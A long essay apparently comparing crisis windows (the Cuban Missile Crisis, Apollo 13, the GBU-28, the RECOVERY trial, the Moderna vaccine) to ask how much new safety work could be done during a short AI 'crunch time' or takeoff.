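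The two sides also need something to trade. The United States had placed the missiles in Turkey only about a year earlier, but they were already obsolete, and officials had discussed removing them before the crisis began. Kennedy could therefore offer Khrushchev a real concession without weakening the US military much. He made the promise in one evening because the missiles were already there to trade.

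## What could be improvised in thirteen days, and what took the following months?

The missiles in Turkey were one of many things Kennedy could use in October 1962 because they already existed. His government spent most of the thirteen days using existing aircraft, ships and plans, or rearranging them under new rules, but it also invented a few things. The best-documented invention, a set of signals for making Soviet submarines surface, played a part in one of the most dangerous moments of the crisis. Most projects that needed new agreements had to wait for the following months, although the two governments had proposed some of them before October.

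### Using, rearranging and inventing

Like the reconnaissance aircraft, the plans for putting American forces on alert already existed. On 22 October the Joint Chiefs moved those forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels. Two days later the command that ran the nuclear bombers went to DEFCON 2, one level below the highest.

The Navy's preparations in early October also drew on existing plans. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) describes the quarantine as a limited version of a contingency plan for a blockade, carried out by forces called up for the larger operation. Even so, some ships left in a scramble. The destroyer *Charles P. Cecil* sailed a day late, on 21 October, apparently because the Navy sent the shore patrol to look for sailors rather than alarm the public by recalling them over the radio. The ship left with 200 of its 350 men and 100 borrowed from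 other destroyers.

Giving the quarantine its legal form was a larger task than borrowing sailors, but it also required no construction. Lawyers had to draft the proclamation, and diplomats had to agree on the vote of the Organization of American States. On the evening of that vote, 23 October, the ExComm discussed how to obtain 20 or 30 merchant ships. CIA's *Executive Committee Meeting on 23 Oct. 1962* (1962), a memorandum by McCone, records that Robert Kennedy said the law allowed the use of foreign ships, and that the group chose to take over American ones. In the foreword to Utz's *Cordon of Steel*, Dean Allard, the Navy's director of history, credits the quarantine's success partly to multipurpose ships and a flexible way of grouping them.

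Rearranging was quick when only a few people had to agree and Washington could reach them easily. Inventing a procedure for use with Soviet submarines was harder because their crews had to learn it too.

### A signal devised in a day

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula in Arctic Russia on 1 October, bound for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The American commanders hunting them did not know about the warheads and had no internationally understood way to tell an unidentified submarine to surface.

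On 23 October McNamara asked the Navy for a way to signal submerged submarines to surface. A chronology by the National Security Archive shows that Vice Admiral Griffin recommended practice depth charges, small explosives used in training. Rusk (1962), in *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24*, sent the American embassy a description of the procedure to pass to the Soviet government. American forces would drop four or five "harmless explosive sound signals", possibly with a sonar code meaning "rise to surface". A submarine that heard them should surface heading east.

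The ExComm discussed the signals at 10 a.m. on 24 October, just as the quarantine took effect. When someone described them as standard, McNamara replied, "This is a new procedure I asked them to set up yesterday." The transcript published by the National Security Archive shows that he expected the sonar code to fail because Soviet crews might not be able to interpret it, so the explosions would have to serve as the warning. Alexis Johnson, the State Department official who had sent the notice to Moscow overnight, had received no acknowledgement. McNamara thought the submarines had almost certainly not heard about the procedure yet.

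Kennedy asked what would happen if a submarine refused to surface. He did not want the first American attack of the crisis to be on a Soviet submarine. McNamara answered that holding back would be extremely dangerous, because the submarine might sink an American ship first. He admitted that this was "only a plan" with many uncertainties. Robert Kennedy wrote later that day that the president seemed most worried during these few minutes.

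### Did the submarines know?

People still disagree about whether the notice reached the submarines. Peter Huchthausen, who served on one of the American destroyers, wrote that Moscow relayed it in a broadcast to its submarines on 25 October, and Drent accepts this. But the Soviet commanders said in interviews that they never received it (National Security Archive, 2012). Their denial probably deserves more weight, since Huchthausen's book contains a lot of imagined dialogue, as Drent himself points out. It does not settle whether the submarine B-59 received the notice, because its captain, Valentin Savitsky, died before historians could ask him.

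A submarine could easily have missed the notice even if Moscow relayed it. The broadcast went out once a day at midnight Moscow time, which was 4 p.m. in the western Atlantic. To receive it, a submarine had to raise an antenna above the surface in daylight while American aircraft were searching for it. At least one crew asked Moscow, without success, to move the broadcast to nighttime in the Atlantic. Sending messages was also difficult, and another submarine needed 48 attempts to get one report through.

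### Aboard B-59

American ships and aircraft closed in on B-59 southwest of Bermuda on 27 October. Its batteries were almost empty, and its cooling and ventilation systems were not designed for tropical water. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by the commander of a radio intelligence team on board, describes temperatures of 45 to 50°C (113 to 122°F) and so much carbon dioxide that men fainted one after another.

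At 4:59 p.m. the destroyer *Beale* signaled with practice depth charges and sonar, and got no answer. Half an hour later the destroyer *Cony* dropped five hand grenades, each about as powerful as a practice depth charge. Orlov said it was like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody beat it with a sledgehammer. American forces also set off explosions to locate submarines from the echoes, so even a crew that knew the code would have had to work out which explosions were the signal.

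The Navy had often used these charges to signal American submarines in exercises, and those crews knew what the signal meant. But nobody had tested it on a crew that might mistake it for an attack.

B-59 surfaced at about 8:50 p.m. without firing. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was traveling on board. The surviving accounts disagree about when the danger was greatest and what he did about it.

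In Orlov's account, the danger came while the submarine was still underwater. After an especially strong explosion, Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff in Moscow, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that war might already have started. He then decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, so Arkhipov deserves only part of the credit in this version.

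In *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) described the danger as coming after the submarine surfaced. He said American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, blinded the men there with searchlights and fired past the submarine. A captain might have dived at once and assumed he was at war. But when Savitsky could see again, he realized the planes were not firing at him. Arkhipov did not mention an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo or anything he had done himself. He was angry that a newspaper had published the story two years earlier.

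Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told the National Security Archive in 2012 that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the nuclear torpedo. A signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Two officers from B-59 also recalled the orders to dive and prepare the torpedo, but the Archive says neither they nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower.

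Arkhipov was there, but he was presenting an official version and had reason to leave out the nuclear torpedo. Some of his details are also doubtful. Drent rejects a similar claim that American Tracker aircraft fired machine guns near the submarine, because the aircraft carried none and their flight reports mention no firing. Savitsky probably called for the nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped calm him, but it is much less clear that Savitsky would have fired it. Accounts of his orders also differ. Drent finds it more credible that firing required a special order from the defense minister, while the National Security Archive describes oral instructions to fire if an American attack broke open the hull.

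If Ketov is right about the timing, the explosions were only part of the problem. The American notice gave instructions for surfacing but didn't describe what would happen afterward. The Navy might have learned how searchlights and low-flying aircraft would look to a crew that had just surfaced by rehearsing at night with one of its own submarines.

The signals took a day to design and required no new equipment. The Navy skipped the trial, and the quarantine began without an acknowledgement from Moscow. This was riskier than an ordinary failure to communicate, because a destroyer captain could reasonably think that the crew below knew the charges he dropped were harmless.

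The Americans also could not use the B-59 incident to improve the procedure, because they did not know how close Savitsky had come to using his torpedo. The Soviet commanders left the incident out of a draft report that December, and the public did not hear about Savitsky's order until 1995. Three days after B-59 surfaced, the destroyer *Blandy* was hunting another of the four submarines, B-130. According to Huchthausen, its sonar operators mistook decoys for torpedoes, and its captain prepared to attack.

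### Shelter for 40 million out of 92 million

On the evening of 23 October, Kennedy asked what the government could do for people living within range of the missiles. Steuart Pittman, the assistant secretary of defense for civil defense, was there to answer. About 92 million people lived within the 1,100-mile range that officials used. Existing buildings had room to shelter 40 million of them from fallout, the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion, but many of these shelters still lacked supplies.

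In the transcript *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, Kennedy imagines that the United States invades Cuba and the Soviets fire 10 or 15 missiles in return. He asks whether the government could evacuate the cities first with five to seven days' notice. Pittman answers that the only protection against fallout is in the cities, with little or none in the countryside. Evacuating people to escape the blast would therefore have taken them away from the shelters.

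Officials suggested moving food supplies, arranging to use more buildings and putting up shelter signs. McCone concluded that "not very much could or would be done" and that any of these steps would cause publicity and alarm.

New shelters needed money, designs and construction, none of which the government could provide in a week. In October 1961, Kennedy had set a goal of full fallout protection. In July 1962, he was still asking Congress for $460 million to help schools, hospitals and other local institutions build shelters, according to Realtime 1960s' *President Kennedy Pushes Fallout Shelters*. He said that "when the skies are clear, no one is interested". Even if Congress had approved the money immediately, builders would have had less than four months before the crisis.

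The government could make better arrangements for a very small number of people. The Office of Emergency Planning's *Emergency Evacuation Plan for the Justices of the Supreme Court* (1962), dated 26 October, describes how a military helicopter would land near the Capitol to collect the nine justices and five congressional leaders.

### What took months

Four pieces of follow-up work show how the two governments used the time after 28 October.

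| Work | Before October 1962 | After the crisis | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bombers and inspection in Cuba | Not applicable | 28 October to 20 November 1962 for the bombers; no agreement on inspectors | Bargaining with Moscow and Havana |
| American missiles in Turkey | Officials had discussed removing them | 27 October 1962 to late April 1963 | Getting Italian and Turkish consent |
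| Hotline | Both governments had proposed better communication | 12 December 1962 to 30 August 1963 | Waiting for Soviet agreement, negotiating and installing |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Talks had begun in 1958 | December 1962 to 10 October 1963 | Arguing over inspection, drafting and ratifying |

The October letters did not settle whether the "offensive" weapons included the Soviet Il-28 bombers, which could carry nuclear bombs. Coleman (2007), in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, shows how unsettled the crisis remained. On 1 November Rusk wondered whether the promised withdrawal might be a "gigantic hoax". American readiness to invade peaked on 15 November, more than two weeks after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Five days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the bombers, which allowed Kennedy to end the quarantine. Because Castro kept the inspectors out,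 the Americans checked the departing missiles from ships and aircraft.

On 17 November McCone warned Kennedy that at least four kinds of short-range missiles were still in Cuba, some of which could carry nuclear warheads. A recording shows that Kennedy's advisers had heard about the Luna launchers on 26 October, and Coleman uses it to challenge the common view that they knew nothing of this danger during the crisis. He argues that Kennedy was more willing than some advisers to accept a permanent military risk in Cuba. Accepting that risk was one way to finish the bargaining within weeks.

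Removing the missiles from Turkey also took more diplomacy than engineering. The fifteen missiles there had become operational only in March 1962, and Turkey's defense minister warned that removing them would damage confidence in the United States. Italy had similar missiles, and the Americans approached both governments together. The National Security Archive reports that Italy had agreed by late January 1963.

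*Memorandum from John McNaughton, General Counsel, Department of Defense, to McGeorge Bundy* (McNaughton, 1963) scheduled missile dismantling to begin on 1 April in Italy and 15 April in Turkey. The government planned to publicize the arrival of submarines carrying Polaris nuclear missiles that month. *Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (McNamara, 1963) reported on 25 April that the last missile in Turkey had come down the day before and that the last warhead there would leave on Saturday. On that schedule, the physical work in Turkey took less than two weeks of the six months after the crisis.

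### The hotline and the test ban

Both governments had proposed something like the hotline earlier in 1962, though it is often described as a product of the missile crisis. According to the history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the United States included rapid communication between leaders in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962. The Soviet Union added a similar proposal to its own draft in July, but would not separate it from the rest of its disarmament program. The crisis made both governments willing to pursue it separately.

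The United States proposed the hotline on 12 December. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, which surprised Washington. Negotiators signed the agreement on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August. The Soviet answer took about sixteen weeks, the agreement another eleven, and putting the line into service another ten.

The hotline used teleprinters, a familiar technology. Its main wire ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, so each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters that printed its own alphabet, with a year's spare parts. Each also promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The negotiators planned for broken equipment, translation and delivery, whereas the surfacing signals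 had depended on one overnight telegram.

A hotline in October would have carried Khrushchev's first letter much faster, and Moscow could have used it to acknowledge the surfacing signals. It would not have reached B-59, because Moscow would still have relied on its daily broadcast to contact the submarine. A fast line also doesn't make its users calmer. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty hotline messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. Miller notes that in one of them the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action.

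Negotiations on the test ban had begun even earlier, in 1958, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union got stuck on how many inspections each country would allow. In August 1962 the Americans and British proposed a partial treaty covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Other countries could detect those tests without sending inspectors.

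After the crisis Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted more. In July 1963 he accepted a partial ban, which left underground tests legal, so the negotiators did not have to settle the dispute over inspections. They met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in ten days, working largely from the earlier draft. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October.

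## What do months permit that days do not?

Engineers, like the test ban negotiators with their earlier draft, work faster when they start with something that nearly fits, but they usually need to test a new device before they can rely on it. Testing can take days or months. In April 1970, NASA took about 38 hours to build, test and deliver an emergency air filter for a damaged spacecraft. In 2020, scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days but needed about ten months to learn whether it worked.

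### Counting attempts

Teams usually need more than one design-test cycle because first attempts tend to have unforeseen faults. If each attempt independently has a one-in-three chance of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33 percent for one attempt, 70 percent for three and 97 percent for nine. In practice, attempts are not independent, because learning from failures improves later ones and a shared misunderstanding can make them all fail.

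The rough sum for counting cycles becomes more realistic if it also subtracts the time people take to notice that they need something new. It is still only an illustration:

cycles = (window − time to notice − time to decide) ÷ time per cycle, rounded down

People may notice the need well after the crisis begins. McNamara asked for the submarine signals on the eighth of the thirteen days. The time per cycle now includes putting the result to use. Here is the sum for two windows, with the same ten-day cycle in each:

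| | 13-day window | 100-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 1 day | 1 day |
| Time to decide | 5 days | 5 days |
| Time left | 7 days | 94 days |
| Divided by a 10-day cycle | 0.7 | 9.4 |
| Complete cycles | 0 | 9 |

The long window is less than eight times as long as the short one, but it allows nine attempts instead of none. Noticing and deciding take up almost half of the short window but only 6 percent of the long one.

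The number of attempts depends as much on the length of a cycle as on the length of the window. A two-day cycle allows three attempts in the 13-day window, while a 120-day cycle allows none in either window. So a team that cannot get more time may still gain an attempt by finding a faster test.

### Apollo 13: a new air filter in 38 hours

On the evening of 13 April 1970, Houston time, an oxygen tank burst aboard Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon. The three astronauts moved into the lunar module, the small landing craft, and shut down the command module to save its batteries for the end of the trip, because only the command module could bring them through the atmosphere. NASA's *Mission Operations Report Apollo 13* (1970), which the flight directors finished eleven days after the landing, records what the controllers knew and did as events unfolded. The controllers had 87 hours from the accident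 to splashdown.

One problem was the air. Both craft used canisters of lithium hydroxide to remove the carbon dioxide that people breathe out. NASA's *Apollo 13 Lunar Surface* explains that the crew could not reach the lunar module's spare canisters, and that the command module's square ones did not fit the lunar module's system. Engineers in Houston had to connect the two using only what was on board. The flight directors' report gives these times, counted here from the accident:

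- About 8 hours: Carbon dioxide is the main supply worry, and people are already working on it.
- About 12 hours: A preliminary procedure is under review.
- By 31 hours: The procedure is ready to send.
- 34 hours: Mission Control starts reading it to the crew.
- 38 hours: The adapter is working and the carbon dioxide level has fallen.

According to NASA's *Apollo 13 LiOH Canister Test*, the engineers required the adapter to work, use materials the crew had, and be simple enough to describe by radio without misunderstanding. They also wanted to finish testing early enough to develop something else if it failed. They made the adapter with a bag from a cooling garment, the cover of a flight manual and adhesive tape.

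They tested it in a chamber on the ground that simulated the lunar module's cabin. Nobody was inside, so they pumped in carbon dioxide to stand in for the crew's breath. They began at 1,100 cubic centimeters a minute, then raised the rate to 2,000, partly to simulate the worst case and partly to get an answer sooner. Data from the spacecraft later showed that the crew was producing about 1,100, so the test was nearly twice as demanding as real conditions. A second run, which began on 16 April, measured how long the canisters lasted, so the crew did not have to use scarce power to send the data to Houston.

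In NASA's *Apollo Flight Journal*, the astronaut speaking from Houston warns the crew that building the adapter will take "four sets of hands, I think." NASA's reports differ on how much carbon dioxide had built up. In the test report, it fell from 15 millimeters of mercury (a unit of pressure) to 0.2, while the flight directors recorded about 7.6 when they told the crew to connect the canisters. The flight surgeon had already recommended raising the acceptable limit from 7.6 to 15, which gave the engineers more time.

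### Restarting the command module

The other new work was a procedure for restarting the cold command module on limited battery power. It had to turn on the systems in an order that left enough electricity for the descent.

The controllers had a version of the restart procedure ready about 31 hours after the accident and kept improving it. They used the launch checklist to establish which switches were on. NASA took the team that had trained for reentry off its normal shifts for two days to write the new timeline, and people tried it in simulators. The crew also recharged the command module's batteries from the lunar module and twice turned on its telemetry for about ten minutes so that controllers could check its condition. Mission Control began reading the procedure to the crew some 70 hours after the accident, then had to pause because of trouble copying the checklist. The crew began the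 restart less than three hours before splashdown and completed it successfully.

NASA had done much of this work before the flight. The flight directors wrote that they had already thought through many of the recovery procedures, and that earlier studies of running both craft on minimum power helped greatly. When they needed something new, they called on the people who had planned the mission. The crew and controllers had also practiced emergencies together.

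### Why days were enough

During Apollo 13, Mission Control completed new technical work in less than a third of the time that Kennedy had. This shows that people can do more than make decisions in a window of days.

The air filter was a small problem with a clear measure of success. The engineers needed to join a canister to a hose, and a gauge showed whether carbon dioxide was falling. The parts were already on board, Houston had a test chamber with the right equipment, and readings every ten minutes showed how the adapter was performing. If any of these had been missing, the work might have taken weeks. For example, if the crew had lacked a suitable bag, nobody could have sent one.

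It also helped that there were only three users, all highly trained and in radio contact with the designers, whereas the Soviet crews who had to understand the 1962 submarine signals could not ask questions.

How much testing is enough depends on the alternative. The astronauts faced dangerous air if they did nothing, so one good chamber test was a strong reason to use the adapter. A healthy person who might never catch a disease can reasonably ask for much more evidence before taking a new vaccine.

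### The GBU-28: one test drop in five weeks

The GBU-28 is a laser-guided bomb that the US Air Force built during the 1991 Gulf War to destroy deeply buried Iraqi bunkers. The fullest account is Kopp (2005), *Raytheon / Texas Instruments GBU-28 Bunker Buster*. In October 1990, three months before the war, the Air Force began studying eleven options, but none could be ready in less than ten weeks. Once the air war started, some bunkers survived direct hits from existing bombs. Planners then considered weapons that would take 20 weeks, ten weeks, or four to five weeks.

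The new bomb's designers saved time by reusing parts. They made the body from old Army howitzer barrels, whose steel was very similar to that in an existing bomb. They took the nose from that bomb's production line and the guidance system from another bomb already in service. The new work was to machine and join the parts, fill the long casing with explosive, and rewrite the guidance software for a heavier weapon.

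- 25 January 1991: The Air Force asks the Army to ship gun barrels for machining.
- 14 February: A senior commander approves the project.
- 16 February: The first bomb bodies fly to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the paint still wet on one.
- 24 February: An F-111 drops a test bomb in Nevada, and it buries itself more than 100 feet (30 meters) deep.
- 26 February: A rocket sled drives another through 22 feet (6.7 meters) of reinforced concrete.
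- 27 February: Two bombs fly to Saudi Arabia, and crews drop both near Baghdad.

Accounts of the project's length range from two weeks (Kopp) to eight weeks (a history of Eglin Air Force Base), probably because they start counting at different events. Geiszler Jones (1991), in *Superbomb got their attention*, gives 17 days, and the Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, gives 28. The request for gun barrels seems a fair starting point because it began the physical work, and counting from it gives 33 days. Counting only from the approval leaves out much of the design.

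Testing was also short. Texas Instruments, which made the guidance system, did a week of wind-tunnel tests instead of a full program that might have taken two years. Kopp says most Air Force bombs undergo about 30 test drops before they enter service, but this one had only one.

Even one drop took a lot of arranging. The Nevada range normally took bookings three months ahead, in 15-minute slots, but the staff fitted this test into a weekend about a week after the first telephone call, according to Sandia Lab News' *How TTR Helped the Air Force Ready a New Bomb* (1991). They had to protect the camera operators' eyes from the guidance laser, find available radio frequencies and put up a 65-foot (20-meter) pole. On the morning of the test, the laser got too cold to work, so they warmed it under a truck's heater.

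One successful drop showed that the bomb could work but provided almost no evidence of how reliable it was, since a weapon that misses half the time would still pass a single test half the time. In Iraq the first bomb missed and the second hit. The ceasefire came the next day, so if testing had taken another week, the bomb would not have been used in that war. The Air Force finished the tests in the following months, and Texas Instruments completed and certified proper software.

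Kopp attributes the speed to engineers who worked on several options at once, with little oversight, and left the paperwork until later. That was reasonable for two bombs used by specialists, when a miss would leave the Air Force no worse off, but it would be a bad way to approve a drug for thousands of hospital patients.

### RECOVERY: 99 days to one reliable answer

RECOVERY was a British trial of possible treatments for people hospitalized with COVID-19. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) is an account by members of the independent committee that monitored the trial's data. It reports that the investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it for approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. On 16 June the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a common steroid,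 reduced deaths.

The steroid was cheap and already in hospitals, but doctors did not know whether it helped COVID-19 patients. A method for finding out already existed. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces it to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s whose organizers kept the paperwork light enough for busy hospitals to take part.

The trial randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of four drugs. The main measure was how many died within 28 days, so the staff could not get a patient's full result sooner, however hard they worked.

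They also needed thousands of patients. About 25 percent were dying, and the investigators wanted to detect a reduction of one-fifth. When the committee first met on 31 March, the trial had 151 patients. If 50 of them had received one drug, a one-fifth reduction would have meant ten deaths instead of twelve or thirteen, a difference that chance could easily produce. The investigators calculated that they needed 2,000 people on each drug and 4,000 on usual care.

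Enrollment in the trial passed 400 patients a day in April. By 8 June, when the dexamethasone part closed, the trial had assigned 2,104 patients to the drug, according to the University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020). *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* gives a total of 6,425 people in the comparison, which leaves 4,321 on usual care. The drug cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving only oxygen. It did not help patients who needed neither. Mahase reported in *Covid-19* that all National Health Service hospitals would hear within 24 hours how to act on the result.

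The whole process took 99 days. A team with 100 days that spent six of them deciding whether to start could not have finished it. RECOVERY made up for its long cycle by testing four drugs at once, which is not included in the formula. But the drugs competed for patients, so each comparison took longer to enroll enough of them.

### The vaccine: a design in days, evidence in ten months

The Moderna vaccine, mRNA-1273, gives the body's cells instructions for making the coronavirus's spike protein, so the immune system learns to recognize it. Scientists had sequenced the virus's genome by early January 2020, and producing the vaccine did not require the virus itself, as *A Review of SARS-CoV-2 and the Ongoing Clinical Trials* explains. The vaccine's makers had settled its sequence by mid-January, according to *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*.

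The Moderna vaccine could be designed so fast because others had already done the hardest parts. Researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had worked out how to hold the spike protein in the shape it has before it enters a cell. In 2015, others began the first human trials of an influenza vaccine that used the same general method. *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* credits the MERS work with paving the way for the Moderna design.

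Testing took much longer. The first trial began on 16 March with 45 healthy volunteers. According to *The Current Status and Challenges in the Development of Vaccines and Drugs*, they received an injection at one of three dose levels and a second four weeks later. That trial could show whether people tolerated the vaccine and produced antibodies, but it was far too small to show whether the vaccine prevented the disease. A second trial began in May to compare doses, and a third began in July with about 30,000 people.

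The third trial gave two injections 28 days apart and counted infections from 14 days after the second, so a volunteer's infection could not count for the first six weeks. The researchers then had to wait for people to fall ill. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports that the vaccine was 94.1 percent effective, based on 196 cases. If the two groups were equal in size, about 11 of those cases were among the vaccinated and 185 among the rest. The first results came in November, about ten months after the design.

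Apollo's engineers had sped up their test by pumping in more carbon dioxide. The vaccine researchers could not do the equivalent without deliberately infecting people. They enrolled more volunteers so that cases would add up faster, but nothing they did could shorten the six weeks.

The January design turned out to be good, so an earlier rollout would have saved lives. But nobody knew that in January, and anyone deciding then would also have had to choose a dose without data.

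| Case | What already existed | What was new | Main test | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 13 air filter | Canisters, hoses, bag, tape | The adapter | Chamber on the ground | 38 hours from accident to use |
| Apollo 13 restart | Launch checklist, trained team | Order of steps on little power | Simulators | 84 hours from accident to restart |
| GBU-28 | Gun barrels, noses, guidance kits | The combined bomb and its software | One drop and one sled run | 33 days from gun-barrel request to use |
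| RECOVERY | Dexamethasone, trial method, hospitals | Knowledge of whether it helped | 6,425 patients | 99 days from first draft to result |
| mRNA-1273 | MERS research, mRNA technology | A vaccine for the new virus | About 30,000 volunteers | About ten months from design to first efficacy result |

All five pieces of work succeeded, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed. Sandia Lab News notes that the Gulf War prompted many development projects at the laboratory and elsewhere, but only the fastest produced anything in time.

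### What else people can do with months

Recruiting people takes time even when they are willing. RECOVERY grew from 30 hospitals at the end of March to 176 by June, and its monitoring committee drew specialists from several fields and countries. A project that needs only a few people who already work together can skip most of this recruiting, which is another reason Apollo 13's controllers were so fast.

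Months also leave time for independent checking. Two statisticians separately programmed each RECOVERY analysis and compared their results before the committee met. The committee saw the interim results but the investigators did not, so investigators who hoped a drug would work could not stop the trial when the results happened to look good. The committee decided to recommend stopping early for benefit only if the reduction in deaths was at least 3 to 3.5 times its standard error, a measure of how much chance could affect the figure.

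Some checking can be done in days. About 40 hours after the Apollo 13 accident, a flight director asked three controllers whether a single failure in the plan to power the command module from the lunar module could cut off the lunar module's main batteries. All three said yes, so he held off. The next shift found a safer version, in which the worst such failure would leave one battery permanently connected. But these controllers were colleagues in the same building, and it takes longer to find a qualified outsider, explain the work and wait for an honest answer.

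People also need time to change their minds. Kennedy's advisers changed theirs in a few days by arguing, but doctors could not have learned by arguing which COVID-19 drugs worked. Many had promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* calls the RECOVERY trial's finding that the drug was ineffective an important and somewhat overlooked result. Without a trial, the drug's supporters could have kept citing patients who took it and recovered.

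When a plan needs someone else's consent, negotiation often determines how long it takes, as with the missiles in Turkey and the hotline. Even the RECOVERY trial involved negotiation, because the British drug regulator several times asked the committee to suspend part of the trial or reveal death rates from an unfinished comparison. The committee declined to release the death rates but sometimes shared other safety data, and it settled each request by discussion, often outside working hours. Sandercock and colleagues recommend agreeing on the committee's role with regulators early, so that the negotiation happens at a calmer time.

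### What the extra time costs

A longer project is harder to keep secret. Kopp argues that improvised weapons are effective partly because the enemy does not know they exist, and each extra week of work on the GBU-28 would have given Iraq another chance to find out. RECOVERY had to keep its interim results secret because doctors who saw early figures might have stopped enrolling patients in a comparison before it could give a reliable answer. The trial office used separate data systems to keep these results from its own investigators for months. That took continual effort, whereas Kennedy needed his advisers to keep quiet for only six days.

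Urgency can also fade before the work is done. RECOVERY's daily enrollment fell quickly after the first eight to ten weeks as fewer people caught the virus, which left fewer patients for the remaining comparisons. If the investigators had spent April improving the protocol, they would have missed much of the first wave and might have had to wait months for enough cases. They did better to start with a simple trial and adapt it later.

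Opponents use the time too. In October 1962, Soviet crews readied more missiles while the ExComm debated. Kopp reports that after the GBU-28's success several governments put more effort into digging deeper, so the bomb, new in February 1991, lost some of its advantage. A virus also spreads while researchers collect data, and patients treated before 16 June missed any benefit from the dexamethasone result.

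As the first wave subsided, RECOVERY's committee had to choose between enrolling more patients for a drug that looked useless, to make the negative result more convincing, and freeing those patients to test something that might save lives. Its members did not know whether a second wave would bring more patients.

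## How long would an AI crunch time last, and could new safety work be done in it?

Serious estimates of how long an AI crunch time would last range from days to decades. If it lasted days, people could only choose among safety methods that already existed. Several recent estimates are roughly a year, which would be long enough to invent and test new methods, but only if people noticed that the crunch time had started and put AI to work on the problem.

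### One day or five years

Hadshar's 2023 account of crunch time does not fix its length. Hadshar thinks a crunch time of one day is so different from one of five years that it may be better to consider them separately. A company could switch off a model or refuse to release it in a day, while five years would be long enough for a university to train new safety researchers from scratch.

In *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, Hadshar also considers how sure anyone would be that crunch time had begun. Someone's estimate of the probability might jump from 5 percent to 65 percent, or hover at 48 percent indefinitely. Kennedy's advisers experienced a sudden jump, because a photograph settled the question in an afternoon. With AI, one company may hold the best evidence, and a crunch time that only one laboratory knows about would go very differently from one that most of the world can see.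 In 2023, Hadshar had found no work on which concrete signs would show that crunch time was starting.

### Fast, moderate and slow takeoffs

Most writing on the length of crunch time uses the term "takeoff speed", which usually means the time from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three speeds in *Superintelligence* (2014).

- Fast, lasting minutes, hours or days: People would have almost no time to think and might notice nothing unusual until it was too late. The outcome would depend on what they had prepared.
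- Moderate, lasting months or years: People could respond with systems they already had, but they would have little time to test different approaches and not enough to create new systems.
- Slow, lasting decades or centuries: People could try one approach after another, train experts and build institutions.

Bostrom reasoned from a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

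Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Once the AI supplies much of the effort, each improvement increases the effort going into the next. Progress then accelerates unless the work gets harder just as quickly. Bostrom therefore thought a slow takeoff was unlikely.

Most current estimates fall in the moderate range, and for some kinds of work, Bostrom's view of what people could do in that range seems too bleak. RECOVERY produced a reliable new answer in 99 days. The new systems Bostrom had in mind, such as political arrangements and network security protocols, need agreement from many people, but a company that wanted to try a new way of monitoring its own AI would need agreement from far fewer.

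The start and end of a takeoff are both hard to define. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit METR, which tests how capable and dangerous AI systems are, proposes a measure that is easier to observe in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). It is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists. Cotra suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon but aren't worried about it expect this number to be low.

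### Why several estimates come out near a year

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Cotra measured crunch time from the point when AI has fully or almost fully automated research at a leading AI company. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten, twenty or thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. Cotra spoke of having 6, 12 or 18 months of warning before radical superintelligence, and treated 12 months as the default. These estimates are an experienced researcher's judgment, not the output of a model.

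Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made a more formal estimate for Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They considered AI that improves only software, running on existing chips. Much depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates until the software nears its physical limits if *r* is above 1, but the acceleration fades if *r* is below 1. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. That is slower than Cotra's default, since ten years of progress in a year is near the bottom of Cotra's range.

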